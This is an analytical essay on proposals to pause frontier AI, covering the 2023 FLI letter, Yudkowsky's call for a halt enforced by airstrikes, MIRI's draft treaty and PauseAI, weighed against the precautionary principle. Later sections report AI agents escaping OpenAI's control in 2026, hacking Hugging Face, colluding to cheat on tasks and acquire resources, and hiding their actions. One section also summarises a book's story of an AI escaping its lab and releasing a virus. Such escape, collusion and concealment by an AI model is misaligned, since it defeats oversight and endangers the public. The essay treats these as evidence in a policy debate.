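# Pausing AI as a precaution: the 2023 open letter, Yudkowsky's call for a halt, and PauseAI

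## The precautionary principle and the 2023 open letter

Since 2023, campaigners have used "a pause on AI" to mean a halt to training AI systems above some level of power, either for a fixed time or until someone can show that going further is safe. Training is the computation, often months long, that produces a model. The proposals leave most AI research alone and target the few companies building the most capable models, known as frontier models. Supporters mainly fear that people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves, perhaps leading to human extinction, though many also worry about nearer-term harms.

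Three campaigns have called for pausing AI as a precaution. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, responded the same month by calling for an indefinite worldwide halt. PauseAI, a protest movement, began that spring. All three hold that people should not have to wait for proof of danger before acting, a line of reasoning much older than the AI industry.

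### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules holding that a serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. The weak form comes from environmental law. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can accept this rule and still decide, after weighing the costs, to do nothing.

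Six years later 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went further. *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (Science and Environmental Health Network, 1998) records their view that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". Under this rule, a factory owner must show that a chemical doesn't poison people before releasing it, whereas normally the factory may release it until somebody shows that it does. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, ask for "scientific near-certainty" of safety, but only where the suspected harm is severe and widespread. They would apply the rule to genetically modified crops but are less worried about nuclear power, whose harms they consider limited and better understood.

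A reversed burden of proof, taken literally and applied everywhere, would forbid almost anything new, since nobody can prove a thing harmless. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to define when a strict version of the precautionary principle is reasonable. He used maximin, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and took from John Rawls the conditions under which it makes sense: the people deciding have no probabilities they can trust, they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and the risk includes outcomes they could not accept. Hopster (2021) explains in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner also restricts the rule to realistic outcomes. Hopster's example of a fear that fails this test is the belief that 5G phone networks damage health.

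Suppose a walker finds a wild mushroom that looks edible but that she can't identify. She has no idea of the odds that it is poisonous, she has dinner at home, and the worst case is liver failure. Under maximin she leaves it alone, as nearly anyone would. If she were starving, the meal would be worth a great deal to her, and the rule would no longer clearly apply. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's version is central, arguing that the precautions people take in practice, such as in navigation, don't fit on any scale from weak to strong. The labels "weak" and "strong" are still useful for reading the open letter, which is well towards the strong end.

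### What the letter asked for

By January 2023 more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT, according to an article by Shani Murray for the University of California. In February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on 14 March. The institute dated its letter 22 March. Its staff had consulted Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several non-profits while drafting it.

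The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include every key actor. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Work on less powerful systems could continue. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it did not want to ban AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

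The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, with outside experts auditing whether developers followed them. Researchers would focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. Developers would also help governments set up a system of regulation, including dedicated authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

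The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Some early signatures were fake because the text leaked before the institute was ready, and pranksters added people who had never seen it. The institute then tightened its checks. It had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and its 2026 list, *FLI Open Letters*, gives 31,810, so most of the signatures arrived in the first six weeks.

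### Where the letter relies on precaution

The letter applies the precautionary principle without naming it. Its central sentence, in bold, says that powerful AI systems should be built only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that people can manage the risks. This reverses the burden of proof. A regulator following the Rio wording would ask whether the evidence of danger was strong enough to justify intervening, whereas under the letter developers would need evidence of safety before starting. The sentence is also stricter than Wingspread in one respect, because it would rule out a system that was harmless but had no positive effects.

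The letter also requires that this confidence be "well justified" and increase with the size of a system's potential effects. This resembles what Hopster calls inverse linkage, in which a worse catastrophe takes less evidence of danger to warrant precaution, provided the danger first passes a minimum test of plausibility. The letter applies the same idea to evidence of safety, requiring more of it as the stakes rise. But it hardly argues that the danger is plausible. It relies instead on a footnote to twelve books and papers, on press interviews in which the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind urged caution, and on OpenAI's own statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", to which the letter responds, "That point is now."

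The letter also calls for the shared protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In criminal law this standard protects the defendant, but here it puts the burden of proof on developers. A footnote claims ample legal precedent and cites the OECD's intergovernmental AI principles, but these require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", a much lower standard that cars are also expected to meet. Nobody in 2023 had protocols that could provide such assurance for a more powerful model, and the letter did not specify what should happen if six months ended without any. Some readers took the phrase as a condition for ending the pause, which could make the pause indefinite. Others took it as a promise that laboratories could satisfy on paper and then carry on.

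To show that restraint is possible, the drafters cite human cloning, changes to the human germline (edits that children inherit), gain-of-function research (which gives pathogens new abilities in order to study them) and eugenics. These are decent evidence that societies can decline to do something they are able to do, but weaker evidence about AI. People rejected eugenics because it was wrong, rather than postponing it until it was safe, and none of the four had large companies racing to sell it to the public. The institute gives a better example in its FAQs. Biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules, and resumed work under them.

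The letter's case for a pause meets two of Gardiner's conditions, since nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe and most people would find the loss of control over civilisation unacceptable. His condition that the gains forgone matter little is harder to meet, because the letter places great value on AI's benefits and closes by looking forward to a "flourishing future" and a long "AI summer". But a six-month pause would only postpone those gains, so it stays fairly close to the case of the walker with dinner at home. A pause of decades would give up more of them, and the objection that precaution also counts against pausing would then carry more weight.

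Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the broad precautionary principle, accepts a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for worst cases to which nobody can assign probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of the threat. Regulation can take many forms short of a halt.

### Why experts signed

Few of the experts who signed seem to have endorsed the text line by line. For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails asking signatories about their views. They wrote to the first hundred with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, and 21 of them gave interviews. Only about a quarter responded, the sample leaned towards MIT, and it included nobody who had declined to sign. As the students acknowledge,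 the study therefore can't show what share of signatories held any given view, though it is much more useful as a record of their reasons.

Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents signed because they thought the industry was moving too fast and wanted to say so in public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not. Alan Winfield, who works on robot ethics, wanted to reach governments because he thought regulators, unlike a thousand signatures, would make a difference.

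Some signatories did reason from precaution. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, observed that engineers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there might be a future "where you only have one shot at getting something right". Phillip Isola of MIT described the opposite attitude, common among developers, that regulation has to wait for a first catastrophe because consequences are so hard to foresee. James Koppel argued that if powerful AI has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, nobody should pursue it. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts were alarmed at the speed of development, but not that they wanted to reverse the burden of proof.

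### Objections and replies

The angriest response came from people the letter cites. Its first footnote opens with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who objected within days. In a statement quoted by Fox Business in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They were concerned with harms that were already happening. The DAIR summary of the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, attributes those harms to "people and corporations deploying automated systems" and calls on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability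 and exploitative labour practices.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made the argument in more detail in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They compared each of the letter's fears with a present harm. They compared the fear of mass machine-made propaganda with the harm of people trusting wrong answers, and cited the news site CNET, which drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41. They compared the end of all jobs with the treatment of workers who had filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour, and the loss of control over civilisation with chatbots that attackers could already trick into revealing private data. They argued that pausing new training would fix none of these problems, and that talk of terrifyingly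 powerful systems would give companies a reason to keep their models secret.

The institute replied that the two sets of concerns are compatible, and listed its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action on misleading AI claims. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose research the letter also cites, gave a more precautionary answer. The Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that he thought it sensible to consider events that look unlikely but would be devastating.

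The critics were right about the remedy. Halting training does nothing for people whom existing systems harm, and the parts of the letter that might help them, such as liability and auditing, don't need a pause. Their complaint that the risks are speculative is weaker, because the precautionary principle exists for harms that have not yet happened. It does require a plausible threat, which 5G was not, and the evidence on whether losing control of AI is plausible has changed since 2023. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test conducted by OpenAI, as Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, recounts in *Statement* (2026). This was a security failure of the sort Kapoor and Narayanan had wanted people to watch for, but it was also a small loss of control, which they had called science fiction. They still resist the wider argument about losing control,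 and the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their current position as treating AI as a "normal" technology, akin to electricity.

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. That could work in principle, but the letter gave no number, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so outsiders could not have known where the threshold was. AI Snake Oil also argued that new abilities were coming less from larger models than from connecting models to other software, which a limit on training would miss. The missing definition was a real flaw in the letter, but a fixable one, since governments later set numerical thresholds for their own rules. President Biden's executive order of October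 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in 2025, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25.

The six-month length of the pause is harder to defend. In the FAQs, the institute conceded that its governance programme would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would channel political will towards it. Yet it also presented the short length as an advantage, because six months was too little time for other countries to catch up. Both claims are plausible, but together they are awkward for the proposal, because a pause short enough to prevent other countries from catching up was too short to produce the protocols that were supposed to end it.

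### What laboratories and governments did

No leading laboratory paused, and Greg Otto, editor of the news site CyberScoop, wrote in 2025 that the big technology companies had not heeded the request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk, who had signed the letter, had his own AI company, xAI, by July. That same month the BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, circulated a counter-letter. Fortune (2023) quoted its view that the pause was unrealistic and "played into the hands of bad actors".

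The heads of the laboratories were more willing to sign a warning. On 30 May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement does not commit anyone to halting AI development, which may be why the laboratory heads could sign it.

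Governments took up the letter's concern about AI risk, but none halted frontier training. By the end of May 2023, 10 Downing Street had invoked extinction risk and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan noted this with some dismay in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), since they saw the people who control the technology as the greater danger. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. Winfield and the other signatories who had wanted regulators' attention got a fair amount of it, though it is difficult to separate the letter's effect from that of ChatGPT itself.

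People in the industry were still reluctant to endorse anything called a "pause". In July 2026 employees of frontier laboratories published an open letter asking for the means to pace AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credited its success partly to the word "pace" and to its request for groundwork that would let somebody intervene later. People who thought it too early to stop could still sign.

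### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The institute instead asked for more. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in autumn 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause and left unclear what should happen when it ended. The prohibition has no time limit and would stay in place if scientists never agreed.

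The condition of scientific consensus restates the reversed burden of proof and roughly specifies who must be persuaded. Public support, which the Statement calls "buy-in", is a separate requirement. Even a perfectly safe technology could fail it, because people might not want to live alongside machines that outdo them at everything. The 2023 letter hinted at this requirement when it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

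The Statement's target is also narrower, since it leaves room for systems far beyond GPT-4 if they fall short of superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The target is vaguer too, because the only sure way to test whether a system meets that description is to build it, and a precautionary rule must apply before then. Nor does the Statement name a body to decide when consensus exists. Aguirre filled in part of this in September 2026, when he asked every country for a licensing regime, which would at least give an authority applications to judge. Companies would have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. He also asked for a halt to AI systems that improve themselves.

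The Statement has drawn wider support than the letter did. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and political figures from left and right, and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. In the institute's own polling, which Mowshowitz cited in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. In 2026 the institute's website listed 134,015 signatures, more than four times the number on the 2023 letter.

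## Yudkowsky's case for an indefinite worldwide halt

The open-ended prohibition in the 2025 Statement is close to what Yudkowsky wanted two and a half years earlier. In an essay in TIME on 29 March 2023, he explained why he hadn't signed the open letter. He thought a six-month pause was better than none and respected the people who asked for it, but he didn't believe anybody had a plan for surviving what came after.

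### The argument

His case rests on four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI care about people. Developers write a fairly short program that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and nobody can read the model's aims from those numbers. Yudkowsky accepted that developers might one day instil care for people, but expected that without it an AI would use people's atoms for something else.
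2. Humanity would lose a conflict with such an AI. He compared it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The AI wouldn't need a body to begin with, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them.
3. A failed first attempt allows no second. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but after this one nobody would be alive to learn.
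4. Making superhuman AI safe could take decades. Researchers needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought safety could take at least half as long.

The fourth premise has the weakest support, since the time it took to build AI is a poor guide to the time needed to make it safe. But even if the safety work took only five years, that would be ten times as long as the letter's six months, so the case against a short pause would still hold. The argument also depends on superhuman AI arriving before the safety work is done, and Yudkowsky gave no date for its arrival. He held that nobody can calculate where the critical thresholds are, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

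He also spent little time on whether machines would go far beyond people. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), a later statement of the argument that Yudkowsky co-wrote, uses the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this is good evidence about well-defined tasks but weaker evidence about running a war or an economy.

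### What he asked governments to do

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. He would have liked an exception for AI that works only on biology, provided nobody trained it on internet text or to the point where it could talk or plan, but he would drop the exception if it complicated matters.

Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap over the years because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. If a new method halves the computation needed, a fixed cap would allow a model that previously needed twice the permitted amount.

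The essay is best known for its passage on enforcement. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the allies should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wanted the United States to convince China that it wasn't seeking an advantage, because he thought a superhuman AI would kill the people of both countries no matter who built it.

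### Prediction and precaution

The open letter called for evidence of safety before anyone went ahead, but Yudkowsky already expected that going ahead would kill everyone. He called this "the obvious thing that would happen", not "maybe possibly some remote chance".

His main argument is therefore a prediction. To justify a precaution, a campaigner has to show that a danger is realistic and grave enough to guard against, but a confident prediction requires showing that every step is likely and that all the steps are likely to be true together. Suppose somebody gives the first premise an 80% chance, the second 80% if the first is true, and the third 80% if both are. The chance that all three are true is then about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This is well below Yudkowsky's confidence but more than enough to justify precaution, so a critic who finds one doubtful step can weaken the prediction without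 refuting the case for caution.

The essay's precautionary argument comes in an aside about consciousness. Yudkowsky thought GPT-4 was probably just imitating talk of self-awareness from its training data. But if GPT-5, which OpenAI has since released, was as big a jump as GPT-4 had been, he thought nobody could justifiably say even "probably" about it. Developers who can't tell whether they have made a self-aware system have no idea what they are doing, he wrote, "and that is dangerous and you should stop". He gave no odds that the system would be self-aware and treated the developers' ignorance as itself the reason to stop, which puts the burden of proof on them.

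Yudkowsky reasons similarly about where to stop. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he asks for a legal limit "drawn sharply and conservatively" short of superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further developers can safely go. He thinks AI companies must stop because he is confident that continuing would lead to extinction, but he is unsure how close that is, so he chooses when to stop as a precaution.

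Critics have mostly attacked the prediction. One commenter on the communications strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, complained that its researchers rarely forecast anything others could check before the catastrophe. Another recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to program a self-improving AI and had dismissed the neural networks that later succeeded. A defender replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as the climate of 2100 is easier to predict than the weather two months from now. A critic pointed out that climate scientists also make forecasts for 2040, so people can check their theory along the way.

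Nate Soares, MIRI's president, defends the forecast by comparing his confidence to that of someone playing the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, who is sure of losing but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. The comparison makes the forecast look better supported than it is, because Carlsen's opponents can study thousands of his games, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

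### Acting on an outlying estimate

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good, debated the essay under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*. One argued that people who know they are outliers among experts should be cautious about extreme actions, even if they have already lowered their confidence because of the disagreement. Otherwise, the reader warned, the most alarmed expert can bring about policies that most others think harmful. The reader granted that Yudkowsky was only advising governments, which would also hear from experts closer to the middle.

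The case for a halt might not depend on Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk. A reader of a repost of the TIME essay compared AI to flying, valuing a safe flight at 10 units and death in a crash at −1,000. If the chance of a crash is p, the expected value of the flight is 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is positive only when p is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. With the same numbers, anybody who puts the risk of extinction above 1% should refuse to build the AI. The reader made up the numbers, and somebody who values the benefits of AI more highly would tolerate more risk. But by this reasoning, people who think Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic can still agree with him about stopping.

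Their estimates have also moved towards his. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) claims that it has "gone mainstream" among AI researchers to believe there is at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to superintelligence. Soares is not a neutral judge, but Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has suggested 10% within twenty years as a reasonable figure to give governments, and in 2024 he put his own estimate above 50%. Soares said on a podcast in October 2026 that humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left, which is still an outlying view. The flight calculation also doesn't count the downsides of enforcing a halt, which could include a war.

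### Force by states and the risk of nuclear war

Many readers took the essay as a call to use nuclear weapons. In notes of 30 and 31 March 2023, Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes and supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He said the allies should be willing to strike even if the data centre's owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. This was the risk of nuclear exchange he had mentioned. He wanted the allies to announce their willingness to strike well in advance, because he thought unclear warnings had helped start both world wars.

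He also distinguishes force by states from violence by individuals. In the 2026 essay, written after a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house, he argues that such attacks can't work. He says that if one company closes, its researchers and chips go to others, and that stopping 5% of AI research would only postpone everyone's death slightly. Lawful force, in his view, can apply everywhere and be predictable, so people know how to avoid it. He gives the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data centre from stolen chips, he thinks the great powers should warn it, try diplomacy, and as a last resort destroy the building with conventional weapons. He doubts North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack.

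Many readers found this reckless. One on the Effective Altruism Forum called bombing Chinese data centres "suicidal", and thought it could make sense only to somebody who put the chance of doom above 99%. Another cited Israel's strikes on an unfinished Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. But a third reader noted that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Treaties also normally bind only the countries that sign them, and another critic observed that even the effort against nuclear proliferation never included an agreement to bomb countries that hadn't signed. Yudkowsky conceded that striking a non-signatory would be "extraordinary", and also cited Osirak.

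The dispute depends less on the overall chance of doom than either side suggests. A strike is worth its risk if it reduces the expected loss from extinction by more than it raises the expected loss from nuclear war. Even someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% could favour a strike, but only if it removed a good part of that 20%. It usually wouldn't, because the spies might be wrong about the site, its owner could rebuild, and by Yudkowsky's own reasoning, closing one data centre achieves almost nothing while others keep running. A strike would make sense only in defence of a ban that already held nearly everywhere, which is how he describes it in 2026. The risk of war is therefore a very strong objection to a few allies attacking China, but a much weaker one to the United States and China jointly warning a smaller country.

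Competition without a treaty could also lead to attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They are concerned more with national security than with a permanent halt, but if they are right, governments would already have reasons to attack one another's data centres. Soares said on the same podcast that the United States already strikes Iranian uranium enrichment sites, and that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence.

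### Whether the tone alienates allies

Some people who shared Yudkowsky's worries thought the essay would hurt their cause. One forum reader expected the proposal to fail and safety advocates to lose the trust of people who still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another reader then sent the article to four friends who didn't work on AI. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone but, given the experts' concern, favoured slowing down drastically. Another supported safeguards but found the article "overwrought" and thought the argument had missing links. The four were a tiny sample, picked for being smart and reasonable, but they were at least willing to think about the argument. Within days, a journalist had raised the essay at a White House press briefing.

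MIRI adopted the blunt style deliberately. In its 2024 communications strategy, it acknowledged advice to be more diplomatic but rejected it, arguing that other groups already make the moderate case, that audiences have grown numb to political language, and that governments won't take such drastic measures unless they hear the full reason for them. MIRI accepted that some people might stop inviting its staff to meetings. Its message still seems to have reached a wide public, though there is no way to know how many policymakers stopped listening.

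### MIRI's turn to policy and the 2025 book

For most of its history, MIRI worked on alignment, the technical problem of making AI pursue what people intend. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment researchers would succeed in time, and noted that ChatGPT had made many more people willing to discuss extinction. MIRI expected that policy and communications would now take priority over research. Yudkowsky, who in 2022 had told AI policy enthusiasts to try banning gain-of-function research first, was still not optimistic. He later explained the shift to policy by saying there was "just nothing else left".

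MIRI's objective became persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime, it asked laboratories and governments to set up an "off-switch", the legal and technical arrangements that would let them stop quickly if they later chose to. The halt would be indefinite, but MIRI still wanted humanity to build smarter-than-human AI once somebody knew how to do so safely, and thought never building it would be tragic.

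In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly end human life. The book reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list, according to MIRI. It includes a story about an AI that escapes its laboratory, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines, and eventually releases a virus. In the book's online *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares caution that this story "isn't a prediction", but the book's title is one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who have themselves been accused of doing AI work that will destroy the world, object that a book with such a title ought to be full of evidence for it. This is a reasonable complaint about the title's certainty, but it matters less to a reader who would want a halt at a 10% risk.

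### The draft treaty

The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies carries MIRI's draft treaty, which turns the measures in the 2023 essay into law. Yudkowsky summarises it as gathering all the expensive specialised chips for large AI models into a limited number of data centres, where people could use them only under international supervision. Article IV sets the limits on training, measured in arithmetic operations:

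| Size of training run | Rule under Article IV |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report to an international agency before starting |
| Above 10^24, or above 10^23 for post-training | Banned, unless the agency grants an exception |

Post-training is further training that refines a finished model. The ban starts at a tenth of the size at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and it applies to governments as well as companies. The agency's technical staff could change the thresholds, including by lowering them as training methods improved.

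A developer in the middle band would hand over its training code and an estimate of the computation, and give inspectors supervised access to its data. The developer could go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend the deadline repeatedly and governments could appeal against excessive delay. During training, inspectors could ask for copies of the unfinished model. If they saw worrying abilities or behaviour, they could halt the run or a whole class of runs. A government that discovered an illegal run on its territory would have to stop and report it.

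The burden of proof changes with size. In the middle band, the agency needs a reason to intervene, much as an ordinary regulator does. Above the ban threshold, an activity is allowed only if two-thirds of the agency's executive council vote for an exception and the director-general considers the activity safe. The draft mentions safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology as possible exceptions, so it is more flexible than the 2023 essay, in which Yudkowsky was ready to give up even an exception for biology.

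MIRI (2025) rejects the compromise of a single laboratory under international control, because it thinks the most likely result "by far" is that everyone dies anyway. This follows from the first premise, since gathering the researchers in one laboratory doesn't teach them how to make an AI care about people. Any such treaty would also need China's participation. A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects Chinese statements, dating back to at least 2017, of willingness to engage on AI governance, though a government can want talks about AI without wanting to stop building it.

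### The authors' review, one year on

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) looks back at the book's first year. Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio had praised the book, and Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress. The retrospective also recounts that Anthropic found its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state, and that agents inside OpenAI broke loose in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, by Gioino's account, and many tried to hide what they had done.

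These events support the first premise, since developers clearly had not made the agents want what they intended. They also give the sceptics, before any catastrophe, some of the evidence they had asked for. The authors can't claim much credit for foreseeing them in the book's story of an escaped AI, because they had said the story wasn't a prediction. The second and third premises remain untested. People found out about the attacks, and Soares himself took hope because, as far as anyone knows, they did no lasting harm.

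## PauseAI: its proposed treaty and its campaigns

PauseAI wants much the same halt as MIRI, which makes its case mainly in books, essays and memos. PauseAI instead relies on volunteers who protest outside AI companies and lobby their own politicians. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started the movement in the spring of 2023, soon after the open letter appeared.

*One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) describes PauseAI as a federation. National chapters, such as those in Britain, France and Germany, are becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own money. PauseAI Global gives new chapters their first funds and coordinates campaigns across countries. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads, is fully independent and works with the others only informally.

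Joseph Miller directs the British chapter, which has held the movement's largest protests. In early 2026 the chapter cost about £100,000 a year to run. About 20 volunteers worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 people turned up fairly reliably when asked.

### The proposed treaty

In the version of its proposal dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign. The treaty would create an international AI safety agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A developer would need the agency's approval before training any model above a certain size, and again before releasing a model.

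The most powerful systems would face a stricter rule. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety "can be guaranteed". A model would count as more powerful if it met any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations
- its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

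Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

The proposal suggests a much lower threshold for ordinary approval, one billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, and a model with one billion can run on a phone. An agency that examined every training run above this threshold would spend most of its time on students and small firms. PauseAI gives the number only as an example and could raise it considerably without losing much safety.

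Inspectors would look for illegal training runs mainly by tracking AI chips. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that print them, so PauseAI thinks governments could track the chips from the factory to the data centre. PauseAI also proposes inspections, monitoring of electricity use, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers.

The version of 4 February 2025 keeps most of this but replaces the comparison to GPT-4 with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects (PauseAI, 2025). GPT-4 scored roughly 86%. A score is easier to check than "more powerful than GPT-4", the phrase that had troubled critics of the open letter. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a model's ability to hack or plan could grow without much change in its score. Companies also now sell models far more capable than GPT-4, so a limit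 that was close to the frontier in 2023 would now forbid them from training models as good as their existing products.

The 2025 version also abandons ordinary treaty-making. After three international summits without a binding agreement, PauseAI wanted a faster process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto. It still wanted every country to buy in, which is hard to do quickly. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. A note to If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lists the IAEA in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and the START arms treaty in 1991, each set up through a separate agreement. PauseAI wants one treaty to do comparable work within a few years.

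By 2026 the movement had described in more detail what would follow a pause. In Miller's summary, the agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman AI. Countries that expected to miss out on its benefits could use the veto to bargain for a share. Once researchers had solved alignment, the agency would control any superhuman AI before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement. The agency would then have extraordinary power, and the veto would be the main check on it. Miller generally defers to MIRI and other organisations on the detailed treaty text.

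### What developers would have to prove

PauseAI's demand that safety be "guaranteed" sets a heavier burden of proof than the open letter's "beyond a reasonable doubt", because a guarantee leaves no room for error. Its proposal calls the pause temporary, but also says that alignment may be unsolvable, and that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. PauseAI also wants strong democratic control over anything developers build, so proof of safety alone wouldn't be enough.

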